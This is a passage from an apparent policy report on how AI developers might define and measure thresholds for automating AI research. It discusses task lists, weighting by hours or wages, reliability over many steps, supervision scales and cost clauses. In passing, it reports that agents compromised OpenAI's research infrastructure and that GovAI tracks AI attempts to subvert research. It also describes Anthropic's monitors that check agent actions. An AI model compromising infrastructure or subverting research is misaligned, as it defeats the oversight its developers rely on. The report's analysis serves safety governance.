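| One task called "carry out a study" | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The AI system is the same in every row, so a company could raise its figure by splitting the coding into more tasks, or lower it to stay below a threshold by splitting the coordination.

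The figure can also rise without anyone manipulating it. Programmers already divide their work into small recorded pieces, such as bug reports and changes to the code, while a decision about what to try next may leave only a line in somebody's notes. A company that compiles its task list from its records will therefore probably divide work most finely where it is easiest to describe, which is often where AI does best.

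### What to weight by

Weighting tasks by hours removes much of this problem. Coding takes 16 hours whether it is listed as one task or eight, so the share stays at 80% if AI can do all eight parts. If AI can do only 14 of the 16 hours, the share again depends on how coding is divided. Listing the other two hours as a separate task gives 30 of 40 hours, or 75%. Keeping coding as one task gives 16 of 40 hours, or 40%, if a task counts only when AI can do all of it, and 80% if a task counts once AI can do most of it.

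Published measures use generous rules of this sort. *Who Counts as Exposed* (2026) has a language model break each task into two to five subtasks, then label the whole task according to the subtasks that take up most of the worker's time. Under that rule, coding would count in full. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) uses a looser rule, counting a task as exposed when technology can perform, transform or reorganise a "nontrivial share of the task core", though it records partial and extensive exposure separately. Such rules are reasonable for estimating which jobs AI will affect, but a developer that used the figures to judge whether AI could replace its researchers would count many tasks that AI can only partly do as tasks it can complete.

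Hours are also a poor measure of importance. The researcher spends four hours choosing what to try next, and that choice determines whether the other work is worth doing. Hours also depend on how fast the person works. If she coded twice as fast, the same work would take her 32 hours, and AI's share would fall from 80% to 75%.

A developer might instead weight tasks by wage cost, reasoning that companies pay more for work that matters more. This makes no difference for one researcher on one salary, but it does when each task is priced separately. Suppose the company could hire an engineer at $100 an hour for the coding, experiments and analysis, but would have to pay $300 an hour for someone who could choose and coordinate well. AI then does $3,200 of the week's $5,600 worth of work, or 57%.

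The problem with wage weights is that they change even when the work stays the same. In the model Autor describes, a technology that makes highly skilled workers better at everything leads them to take over some tasks from less skilled colleagues, and the pay for those tasks rises although the tasks are unchanged. AI would change the weights more directly. If it lowered the price of coding, experiments and analysis to $10 an hour, AI's share of the week's cost would fall from 57% to 12% with no change in the work.

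The most attractive weight is the effect on the result, because the threat model is about research output. Economists have a standard way to write this. In a version for five tasks, output is

*Y* = *y*₁^*w*₁ × *y*₂^*w*₂ × … × *y*₅^*w*₅

where each *y* is the amount of one task and the weights *w* add up to 1. If choosing what to try next has a weight of 0.4, doing 10% more of it (or doing it 10% better) raises output by about 4%. Suppose coding and analysis have weights of 0.2 each, and experiments and coordination 0.1 each. AI then does tasks with half the total weight.

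But those weights are invented, and it is hard to see how a company would measure the real ones. Two heads of research could disagree by a factor of two about how much the choice of experiment mattered to the same project. Tasks may not even have separate weights. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps in which every step is necessary for any output. If research were like that, leaving out any task would lose the whole result, so no task would have a share of its own. Real research is probably a mixture, since poor coordination harms a study much less than having no code does.

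None of these weights accounts for the order of the work, which Demirer and colleagues show can matter a great deal. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps and the data scientist checks only the report, the firm has merged those steps and the check into one task, leaving three tasks instead of five. Because a single check covers the whole chain, the firm may also give AI a neighbouring step that a person would do better, to avoid handing the work back and forth.

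Consistent with this account, Demirer and colleagues found that AI-executed steps occur in consecutive blocks far more often than chance would produce. Among workflows with the same share of steps that AI could help with, people used AI for fewer of those steps when they were scattered. A language model supplied the order of steps for part of the data, but the pattern also appeared in the rest, where practitioners had documented the order.

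In the 40-hour week, coding, running experiments and analysis follow one another, so the work changes hands twice, once to the AI and once back. An AI system that could choose, run experiments and coordinate, but couldn't code or analyse, would also do three of the five tasks. The work would then change hands four times, and the company would probably get much less out of it.

Hours are the best default unit for a threshold. Anybody can check a time record, and splitting a task into smaller ones changes the result less than it would with other units, as long as the developer counts the hours for the part AI can do when it can't do the whole task. The developer should also name the work that people still do, because "80% of hours, with people still choosing what to try next and coordinating" is far more informative than the 80% alone.

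### Work that falls between the tasks

On Wednesday, while plotting her results, the researcher notices that the new training method does better only on test problems that also appear in its training data. The experiment therefore can't show whether the method improves reasoning, which is what she wanted to know. She stops the study, saving the team two weeks, and records the day's work as "analysis" on her time sheet. An AI system could have produced the same correctly labelled plots and passed them on without noticing the problem.

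Task lists miss such work because they have no entry for it. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues published what became the most cited estimates of how much American work language models could speed up. They warned that it was unclear whether occupations can be broken down entirely into tasks, and that their analysis would be largely invalid if most work can't be broken down that way. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that later studies often reuse the estimates without the warning. It calls what a task list leaves out the "connective tissue" between its items.

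Lund and colleagues also cite indirect evidence that task lists work worst where judgement and relationships matter most. Yin and colleagues repeated the 2023 exercise with three newer models as raters and the same scoring instructions. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between the raters, and they disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental with physical work. Raters can disagree for other reasons, such as vague descriptions, so the evidence is only suggestive. It is still a reason to be cautious about using task lists for research, where senior people spend much of their time supervising.

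Autor argues that some tasks belong together. His example is a software company's help line where the technician knows only what is on the screen. The machine looks up known problems, the technician makes polite conversation, and the caller's problem goes unsolved. Autor was writing about mid-skilled jobs, but a laboratory could divide its work just as badly if AI analysed the data and a person who had never looked at the data decided what to try next.

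Noticing that a question is wrong is better tested as part of other tasks than listed as a separate task. Nobody can say when the separate task would start, and telling a model to look for a flawed question gives away much of the answer. Instead, an analysis could count as finished only if it includes a judgement on whether the data can answer the question, and the developer could include some studies where the data can't.

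Defining tasks more coarsely also captures this work, because "carry out a study" includes whatever happens between the steps. But such a task stays at 0% automated until AI can do all of it, so it gives no warning that AI is getting close. A developer can define the threshold by the whole study and track progress toward it with a finer list of tasks.

### Why the list goes out of date

A list of tasks describes work at one point in time, but automation changes that work. A review of the task model that Restrepo (2025) co-wrote treats the creation of new tasks as a basic effect of technology, alongside automation. According to Autor, new tasks usually go to people first, because people can improvise when something unexpected happens, and the tasks become easier to automate as people work out a procedure and write it down.

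Much of this change happens within jobs whose names stay the same. Autor, Levy and Murnane attributed almost half of the effect they found to such changes. Autor reports a similar finding from Germany, where tasks changed mainly within detailed occupations between 1979 and 1999. A fixed list will therefore tend to understate how much work has changed. Official lists do change, though sometimes slowly. The United States first issued its *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* in 1939 and last revised it in 1991. Lund and colleagues count twelve updates since 2023 to O*NET, the database that replaced it, with tasks dropped, added and re-rated.

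Return to the researcher a year later. AI now does her old coding, experiments and analysis. She spends 16 hours a week checking its output, 6 writing instructions for it, 10 choosing what to try next and 8 coordinating. Because experiments have become so cheap, AI also does twenty times as much coding, running and analysis as she used to. There are at least three ways to state how much of the work is automated:

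- On last year's list, with last year's hours, AI does 32 hours of 40, or 80%.
- On a list compiled from her current time sheet, AI does nothing, because she works every hour on it herself.
- If the company counts everything that gets done, at the hours a person would have needed, AI does 640 hours and she does 40, so AI's share is 94%.

The 94% is inflated because nobody would have paid a person to run most of those experiments. Autor similarly notes that as routine calculation became cheaper by orders of magnitude, people used vastly more of it, and a single web search now involves an enormous amount. Work done only because it is cheap can inflate OpenAI's count of agent-workdays in the same way.

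Statisticians who measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods face much the same problem. A fixed basket lets them compare like with like each year, but it gradually stops resembling what people buy, because shoppers switch to whatever has become cheaper and buy products that didn't exist before. Choosing a new basket every year keeps it realistic, but a change in its total cost may then come from the new contents instead of from prices. A common solution is to update the basket at intervals, price the old and new baskets for the same period, and use that overlap to join the two series.

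A fixed task list suits a commitment because the developer can't postpone a threshold by adding tasks that people still do. OpenAI's thresholds already use 2024 as a baseline for output and speed, and a developer could fix its task list in the same way. However, AI could then do every task on the 2024 list while people remained essential to the research because of new work that the list omits.

An updated task list is better for judging whether people are still essential, but a threshold based on it might never trigger. People tend to move to the work AI can't do, and in the "expanding pie" picture of AI progress there is always more such work. AI could do nearly everything researchers did in 2024 and still score low on a list of what they do now.

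A sensible compromise is to write the fixed list into the framework, review it every year, and score the same models on the old and new lists whenever it changes. The company has an interest in the outcome, so it should publish both scores and its reasons for each addition and removal. It should also record the checking of AI output separately, as work the automation creates. If checking counted as ordinary research, an unreliable AI system would add human tasks to the list and make the threshold seem further away.

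### Testing a task definition

Maher (2011), in *Action Individuation*, argues that actions differ in what licenses them and what they license in turn. His argument is philosophical, but it also gives a practical rule for dividing work. A task starts when somebody is entitled to begin it and ends when its result entitles somebody to start the next task. The boundaries between tasks are therefore handovers, which people can usually find in a company's records.

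A usable definition then has to state five things. "Analyse the results" states none of them, but a developer could fill them in like this:

| Part | For "analyse the results" | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The last planned experiment has finished | The AI gets credit for tidy cases where somebody has already done the preparation |
| Inputs | The experiment plan, the code and the raw logs | A person slips in background knowledge that the AI would otherwise lack |
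| Result | A report giving the size of the effect, the uncertainty, and whether the data can answer the question | A correct chart counts as an analysis |
| Judge | Two researchers who did not design the experiment and don't know who wrote the report | Whoever wants the task finished decides that it is |
| Permitted help | A fixed computing budget and one question to the researcher | The researcher does the hard part through hints |

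The people who do a job may be poor judges of whether a machine could do it. Autor and a colleague asked American workers how much of their day they spent on short, repetitive tasks, to learn which jobs were easy to automate. Service workers such as cleaners and security guards reported about as much repetition as clerks did, and transport workers reported substantially more. Mopping a floor is repetitive, but it was very hard to automate at the time. Autor advises asking workers which concrete tasks they do and having outside experts classify them.

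The developer can test a definition of a task by asking two people who know the field, but did not help write the definition, to mark where each task starts and ends in the records of an ordinary week. If one finds four tasks and the other finds nine, the definition is not ready.

Some tasks will fail the trial however carefully they are worded. "Choose what to try next" can have a clear start and end with a written plan, but it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and by then many other factors will have affected the outcome. The developer should keep such a task on the list and mark it as untested. Dropping it from the original 40-hour week would raise AI's share of the hours from 80% to 89%, and dropping coordination as well would raise it to 100%.

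## Drawing up a list of the tasks in AI research

To say that AI does 80% of the work in AI research, a developer needs a complete list of that work, but no list is generally accepted. Toner and colleagues attribute this to how new the field is and how fast it changes. Without a list, people tend to track whatever is easiest to measure, which Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) calls "streetlighting". For example, it is much easier to test whether a model can fine-tune a small language model than whether it can coordinate five projects that share a million lines of code and have no clear criterion for success.

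To list the tasks, the developer chooses whose work to cover, finds out what those people do, groups the results, checks for missing work, and then sets rules for disputed cases.

### Choosing whose work to cover

The list should cover the work of the same people as the threshold, and companies define this group differently. Anthropic's threshold names research scientists and research engineers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how agents have changed the company's work, defines a "researcher" as any member of the research organisation, including some who build infrastructure or manage projects.

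Whether the list includes managers' work can change the result a great deal. Suppose 80 researchers spend 10% of their time setting priorities, and their 20 managers spend 60%. Setting priorities then makes up 10% of the researchers' work but 20% of the whole group's. A developer that left out the managers would halve the weight given to setting priorities, which agents rarely do.

The developer also has to decide whether safety research counts. Toner and colleagues define AI research as work that improves AI's capabilities, including hardware design where it contributes to that. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), includes safety and security research. It seems best to include safety research and label it separately. Chan and colleagues want companies to compare how fast automation advances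 in safety and capabilities research, because safeguards could fall behind if only capabilities research speeds up.

### Finding out what people do

O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 jobs, is the obvious starting point. It draws largely on surveys of workers. Eloundou and colleagues used it for their 2023 estimates, counting a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with extra software, could cut the time needed by at least half without loss of quality. A job could therefore be fully exposed and still need a person for every task, so exposure scores are more relevant to assistance thresholds than to replacement thresholds.

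The O\*NET database is too vague to list the tasks in AI research. Its nearest occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which, as Epoch AI points out, could cover almost everything an AI engineer does. The database is vague partly because it covers the whole economy. The O\*NET Center's *AI Impact Review* concentrates on methods that work efficiently across all occupations. It notes that organisational psychologists have done less of this research than economists and computer scientists, although they have studied the requirements of jobs for a century. A developer with only one occupation to describe can study it more closely, as these psychologists do.

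One way to list the tasks in AI research is to interview researchers. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* observed that groups testing AI had started by picking individual tasks that intuitively seemed relevant to research. Its small study produced six categories of work: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Interviews can reveal work that leaves no record, but people may forget routine chores or describe a tidier process than the one they follow.

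Time diaries are better at recording chores. Chan and colleagues propose software in which an AI system sorts what is on a researcher's screen into eleven categories. Eight are ordinary research activities, such as writing code, reading papers and attending meetings, and the other three are directing AI assistants, reviewing their output and debugging their behaviour. The software would miss work done away from the screen, such as solving a problem on a walk, and employees may reasonably object to it.

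Anthropic instead sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them at the finest level, or about 40 sampled tasks for each. No other list here draws on as much evidence of actual work. But a single month can be unusual. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and teams then had to reorganise their work around new restrictions. A list based on OpenAI's records for those weeks would have overstated the usual share of reorganising relative to training.

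Logs of what people ask agents to do are easier to collect, and OpenAI sorts its own logs by Epoch AI's 2026 categories. These logs show how people use agents, but a developer should not build the task list from them because they omit work that nobody gives to an agent.

| List | Where the entries come from | Grain | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| O\*NET's closest job | Largely surveys of workers | 15 tasks | Entries too broad to tell kinds of AI research apart |
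| Epoch AI, 2024 | Interviews with a small group | 6 categories | No separate entry for allocating computing power or checking AI output |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Published studies and brainstorming | 6 phases, over 60 tasks | Tasks its compilers didn't think of, and the hours each takes |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Epoch AI's phases, applied to agent logs | 6 phases, with some finer types | Work that nobody gives to agents |
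| Anthropic, 2026 | One month of company records | 378 entries at the finest level | Work that leaves no record |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Proposed categories for tracking software | 11 categories | Thinking away from the screen |

### Grouping the entries

Epoch AI's 2026 list groups tasks by phase of the research cycle: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. "Running" is divided into monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping the service that customers use reliable, each with several tasks. Epoch AI decided against grouping tasks by the stage of a model's development because tasks such as writing code for experiments would have appeared several times. OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration* (2026), labels tasks both by research area, such as safety or alignment, and by type, such as launching a training run.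 This lets a developer compare areas without listing the same task under each.

Grouping tasks by role is riskier. Toner and colleagues assign the first two of the 2024 categories to scientists, the next two to engineers, and the last two to both. That makes analysing results an engineer's task, but they also list interpreting unexpected results as a scientist's task. A threshold that covered only engineers would therefore require someone to decide which results were unexpected.

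Epoch AI splits a task into parts if AI would plausibly automate those parts at very different times. OpenAI's November figures suggest that this is a good rule. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them, a difference that a single entry for "training runs" would hide.

Epoch AI also used finer divisions for work that needs "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about whether AI can do it. This helps track progress, but it lowers AI's share in a simple count of tasks as long as AI remains weak at those decisions.

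### Checking for missing work

Epoch AI published its list with a form on which researchers could report errors and omissions. This is a sensible start, though people notice errors more easily than omissions. A stricter check is to ask researchers who did not help make the list to record a normal week and sort their hours into its entries. If 20 people record 800 hours and 64 of those hours fit no entry, the list misses at least 8% of their work. The developer should examine those hours before adding an "other" entry.

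Two separate sources also allow a rough estimate of how many tasks both have missed. Suppose interviews turn up 50 tasks and work records turn up 60, with 40 in common. The records contain 40 of the 50 tasks from the interviews, or 80%. If they contain the same proportion of all tasks, the total is 60 / 0.8 = 75. The two sources together found 70, so about five are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that the sources miss tasks independently, and some tasks, such as a quiet conversation that stops a bad project, could easily be absent from both.

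The developer should also ask what people have stopped doing. Chan and colleagues warn that surveys can miss the gains from automating a task once researchers no longer think of it as part of their job. This may already be happening at OpenAI. Several teams there held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. A new diary study of that team might find no one giving this help, although agents now seem to provide much of it.

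Some tasks may also matter only because people do the research. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarises the main findings, which AI systems might not need if they can share findings in other ways. It adds that future systems could make progress in ways quite unlike today's research, and a list of human tasks would then miss what mattered. A replacement threshold should not remain unmet just because AI is bad at a task that is no longer needed, so the list should mark tasks that exist only to keep people informed. The developer should be careful about dropping these tasks, though, since people also use such memos to oversee the work.

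### Three disputed cases

A list of tasks needs a rule for work that fits more than one entry. Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code, its coding agent, gives each session one of nine labels, for the activity that best describes the session's goal. This is quick and avoids double counting, but it leaves out any second purpose. For example, a session that begins as a bug fix and ends with the discovery that the whole experiment is flawed still gets one label.

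The next table sorts three ordinary pieces of work under Epoch AI's 2026 list and the categories Chan and colleagues propose for tracking time. Neither source classifies these cases, so the placements are this report's interpretation.

| Piece of work | Epoch AI | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a failed training run | Run | Running experiments or debugging code, but directing AI assistants if an agent makes the fix |
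| Choosing the next experiment | Decide | Designing experiments and formulating hypotheses |
| Reviewing a colleague's result | Analyse, or communicate if the main purpose is feedback | Analysing results, but reviewing AI output if the colleague's agent produced it |

Epoch AI's list classifies work on the failed run by its purpose, while the time tracker classifies it by what the researcher is doing. If she hands the repair to an agent, her hours move to a different category in the time tracker. Chan and colleagues would regard a widespread shift of this kind as strong evidence of automation, but the new category doesn't record what the agent was repairing.

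The second case could affect whether a company thinks it has crossed a threshold. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours choosing an experiment and 12 hours designing it, and AI takes over the design. Epoch AI's list separates the two tasks, so it shows that AI does all of the design work while a person still chooses the experiment. The other list combines them into one category, so it shows only that AI does 75% of the work.

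In the third case, the time tracker distinguishes checking a person's work from checking an agent's, but Epoch AI's phases do not. A developer using those phases would therefore have to record checks of AI output separately.

A developer can avoid most of these conflicts by giving each piece of work two labels, one for its purpose and one for how the person did it (by hand, by directing an agent or by checking an agent's output). Fixing the run would then always count as "run", whoever did it. The developer should also record its decisions on hard cases so that next year's reviewers treat similar cases the same way.

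### Whether choosing questions and judging results are tasks

Researchers disagree about whether the list should include choosing what to study and judging what the results mean, alongside tasks like fixing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering from research and counts writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as engineering. *TastyBench toward measuring research taste in LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar division and notes that there are many tests of engineering skill but few of anything else. It defines research taste as the intuitions and judgement that guide decisions throughout the research process. If that is right, taste affects how well someone does every task, and listing it separately would be misleading.

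Evidence from OpenAI gives this view some support. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la …* (2026) describes interviews in the November report about who came up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea and said that AI had helped implement them. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring said the same of both models. Some researchers complained that agents lack taste and produce "AI slop" that people have to check closely.

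Other evidence suggests that AI can learn these skills much like any other. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said they came up with the main idea themselves, but that it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. A researcher who still thought people had the advantage had "no confidence" that it would last.

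Neither body of evidence is strong. The experiment began with two written ideas and a benchmark for comparing them, while a researcher deciding what to do next starts with neither. The interviews depend on people dividing up credit for their own work, and it is hard to say who should get credit for an idea that worked only after an agent changed it. OpenAI found that agents do little high-level planning, but it measured this by how much they write. The finding could mean that agents plan badly, that researchers don't ask them to plan, or that a plan is shorter than a program.

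Epoch AI's approach is more useful for a threshold. It lists decisions as tasks, including decisions about what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. These decisions happen at identifiable moments, and a developer can find out who made them. The developer should report these tasks separately instead of averaging them with the rest, and should also keep testing judgement within other tasks.

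It is often hard to say who made a decision, so Chan and colleagues propose surveying staff each time a company makes a high-stakes choice, such as launching a large training run or dividing computing power between teams. Staff would record whether AI supplied the options, analysed the data, raised a concern that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes, and would rate how crucial AI's contribution was. The answers will be subjective, and researchers may have reasons to play down AI's role. Even so, the surveys could help a developer see AI moving from supplying analysis to making recommendations that people simply accept.

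### The metrics GovAI recommends

The survey of decisions is one of 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. Some measure how much of AI research AI does, while others track how fast AI is progressing and whether people can still oversee the work. They recommend different starting points for different organisations:

| Who | What to track or build first |
|---|---|
| Companies, on safety compared with capabilities | Tests of AI on research tasks, and staff surveys of how much AI helps |
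| Companies, on oversight | AI's part in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and lists of what AI may do without approval |
| Companies, on the extent of automation | Number of researchers, uses of computing power, and computing's share of research spending |
| Governments | Confidential reporting of AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, uses of computing power, and computing's share of spending |
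| Outside organisations | Public estimates of researcher numbers and computing use, plus survey questions and time-tracking software |

Several of these metrics don't require a task list, so they are a useful check on the ones that do. If a company spends $3 billion on computing power and $1 billion on researchers, computing takes 75% of its research budget however the researchers' work is divided into tasks. A rising share could mean that AI is replacing labour or that chips have become more expensive. The number of researchers is also ambiguous. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so a company could automate much of its research and still hire more people.

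They therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI takes a larger part in important decisions while reviewers also find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either result alone. The defect count is among the hardest metrics to produce, because a company would need to track which parts of each output AI wrote and agree on what counts as a defect. In a scientific analysis, reasonable people may disagree about what counts, and an error may be found only long after publication.

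Companies have begun to publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people and monitoring systems oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. OpenAI argues that the law should require developers to track and report their progress toward AI that improves itself.

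Both companies also borrowed from Epoch AI's list within three months of its publication. OpenAI took the six phases and measured how much text its agents produce in each. Anthropic compiled its own tasks and took the rating scale, which runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at level 4 it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Because OpenAI's figures measure how active its agents are in each phase and Anthropic's measure how independently its model works, they can't be used to rank the two companies.

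Even on the shared scale, a 5 may mean different things to Epoch AI and Anthropic. Epoch AI rates one listed task at a time, so an agent that receives a clearly described fault and repairs it alone could plausibly earn a 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's level 5 as a system that identifies a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement. An agent that waits for somebody to point out the fault would not meet that description.

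## Saying what "fully automate" requires: reliability, supervision and cost

After listing the tasks, a developer has to define when AI counts as doing them. Google's automation level describes a model that "can fully automate" a team's work, and Anthropic's describes models that could "fully substitute" for its researchers. Both companies limit the cost, but neither phrase specifies a success rate or how much human help is allowed. A model that completes nine studies in ten with daily guidance could therefore be judged to meet or miss either threshold.

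A drafter has six conditions to fix. For an invented task, a two-week study comparing two training methods, they might look like this:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Success rate | The model completes as large a share of studies as the researchers did last year |
| Quality | Two researchers who don't know who did the study would rely on its result |
| Human help | One question to the person who requested the study, and no corrections before delivery |
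| Time | Delivery within two weeks |
| Cost | At most twice what the researchers cost, counting computing power, checks and failed attempts |
| Tools and reorganisation | Whatever five engineers could build in three months, with no extra work for the people requesting studies |

### Reliability over many steps

Small error rates add up over a long piece of work. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result, it completes a 20-step chain about 36% of the time (0.95^20). To complete 80% of such chains, it would need to get 98.9% of the steps right.

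That calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. In practice, agents run tests, read error messages and try again. Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong steps and the model then gets one more attempt. Each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.988, and the whole chain succeeds 79% of the time. Unlimited attempts would raise this only to 81%, because the remaining failures come from mistakes the check missed.

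The timing of checks also affects how many steps the model needs. If a perfect check comes only at the end, the model needs 2.8 full runs on average to get one good result, or about 56 steps, compared with about 21 steps if a perfect check follows every step.

Errors may also cluster. Imagine a model that gets every step wrong in the 5% of studies that use an unfamiliar type of data, and every step right in the rest. Its success rate per step is still 95%, but it completes 95% of studies instead of 36%, and retrying doesn't fix the other 5%. A developer therefore can't infer a model's reliability on whole studies from its success rate on single steps, and has to test it on whole studies, with the checks and retries it would have in real use.

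### What counts as success

Changing the required success rate can change a model's measured time horizon more than tenfold. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured a horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate for the model, which was released in late 2025, and 27 minutes at 80%. If horizons double every three and a half months, as the LessWrong critic of OpenAI's threshold assumed, the 80% horizon would take about a year to reach the current 50% figure. METR's template for a safety framework uses the 50% standard, and would probably come into force much later if it used 80%.

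These results also suggest that errors cluster. If a model with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes failed at a constant rate per minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is much lower, which suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 failed some short tasks and completed some far longer ones. The estimates are rough, though. METR put the upper limit for the 50% horizon at over 20 hours and said this high limit was probably noise from limited test data.

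A 50% success rate can be enough when success is easy to recognise. If five copies of a model attempt the same task and their errors are independent, at least one will succeed 97% of the time. When the task is to write a program, an automatic test can identify a working one. But if five studies reach different conclusions and only one is sound, it is hard to identify which, so a developer should require a higher success rate for work that is hard to check.

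Running copies side by side also saves time. If a model succeeds on half its attempts and makes them one at a time, one task in eight will still be unfinished after three attempts. Without a time limit, the developer could count those tasks as automated even if the results arrived too late to use. Meeting a time limit may require the developer to pay for several attempts at once.

If researchers get a usable result from only 60% of their studies, it would be odd to require 95% from a model that replaces them. Their record is a fairer standard, provided that the model's failures are no more harmful than theirs. A wrong result that looks right is much more harmful than an obvious failure, so a developer may want to limit such results separately.

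The drafter also has to define an acceptable result. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a staff member counted a task as completed only if they would want to use the result in practice. When asked to move an article to two websites, an AI system transferred some of the text to one of them but handled the footnotes badly, so it did not pass. The staff member also stated how much help was allowed: two rounds of comments on one task and none on the others. This standard is sensible for one person's job, but a company would need judges with less of a stake in the outcome.

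### How much supervision is left

Engineers have long used scales to describe how much control a person keeps over a machine. The best known comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 work on remotely operated undersea vehicles, and in its usual form it has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down, and finally suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first, and the levels differ in how much it reports to the person afterwards. At level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the person.

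The scale that Anthropic borrowed from Epoch AI for its 2026 automation index concerns who does the work as well as who decides:

| Level | AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional help with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | Works as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives the work and reviews everything |
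| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Makes the decisions and puts the parts together |
| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves the result |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

When Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research, people were still supervising all of that work. Claude could lead 100% of the research without fully substituting for the research staff, because the company would still need people who understood the work well enough to correct it. According to Mint, Anthropic found that Claude had not reached level 5 in any area of the work it measured.

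The scale doesn't record how long the supervision takes. The task would be at level 4 whether approving the result took a minute or an afternoon. The level also depends on how much work counts as one action. An agent that spends a day on an experiment and then waits for approval is at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5 if the whole experiment counts as one action. But during that day it may run hundreds of commands without asking anyone, and for each of those it is at level 7 or above.

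The supervisor's expertise also matters. Anthropic found that in a typical session with its coding agent, people make most decisions about what to do and Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knows about the field, the more work Claude does for each instruction. In a trial supervised by a company's best scientists, some of the apparent automation may therefore come from their skill in giving instructions. A threshold should specify what kind of person may help, as well as how much.

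A threshold should treat safety monitoring separately from help with the work. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checks every action by agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before the agent carries it out. In August 2026 the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system reviews completed actions and sends about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week to people. These systems look for dangerous behaviour rather than poor research. If a threshold counted them as human involvement, a company could stay below it because it monitored its agents well.

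The requirement for little or no human help needs to be paired with a standard of quality. Otherwise, a company could move a task from level 4 to level 5 by telling its staff to stop checking the results, even though the system was no more capable than before.

### What checking costs

In the earlier example of a 40-hour week, AI does 32 hours of the researcher's work and leaves her with 8, a fivefold gain if she never checks its output. But if checking takes a quarter as long as doing that work herself, it adds 8 hours, which brings her total to 16 and cuts the gain to 2.5 times.

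| Checking time, as a share of the 32 hours | Hours she still works | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 times |
| 10% | 11.2 | 3.6 times |
| 25% | 16 | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 24 | 1.7 times |
| 100% | 40 | None |

She may also have to redo work that fails the check. If checking takes a quarter of the 32 hours and redoing failed work by hand takes a tenth, she works 19.2 hours in total and the gain is about 2.1 times.

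The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code, and that Anthropic described this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law. More capable models could ease the problem by making fewer mistakes, or worsen it by producing more code than anyone has time to read.

She could save time by checking less. Suppose 5 of every 100 results are wrong and she carefully checks a random quarter of all the results. On average, she will find 1.25 of the 5 errors and pass on the other 3.75. Whether that is acceptable depends on the work. A wrong label on a chart does little damage, but a wrong result in a safety test could lead the company to release a dangerous model.

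Preparing work for AI takes time as well. If colleagues have to write much more detailed requests than they would for a human engineer, they are doing part of the engineer's job. An extra hour on each of a thousand requests a year would take about half of one person's working year. That time should count as human help, even though it comes before the AI starts.

### Comparing the cost clauses

Anthropic's replacement threshold requires "competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)", while Google's requires "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". A model that does the same work as people at three times the cost would meet Anthropic's cost condition but almost certainly not Google's.

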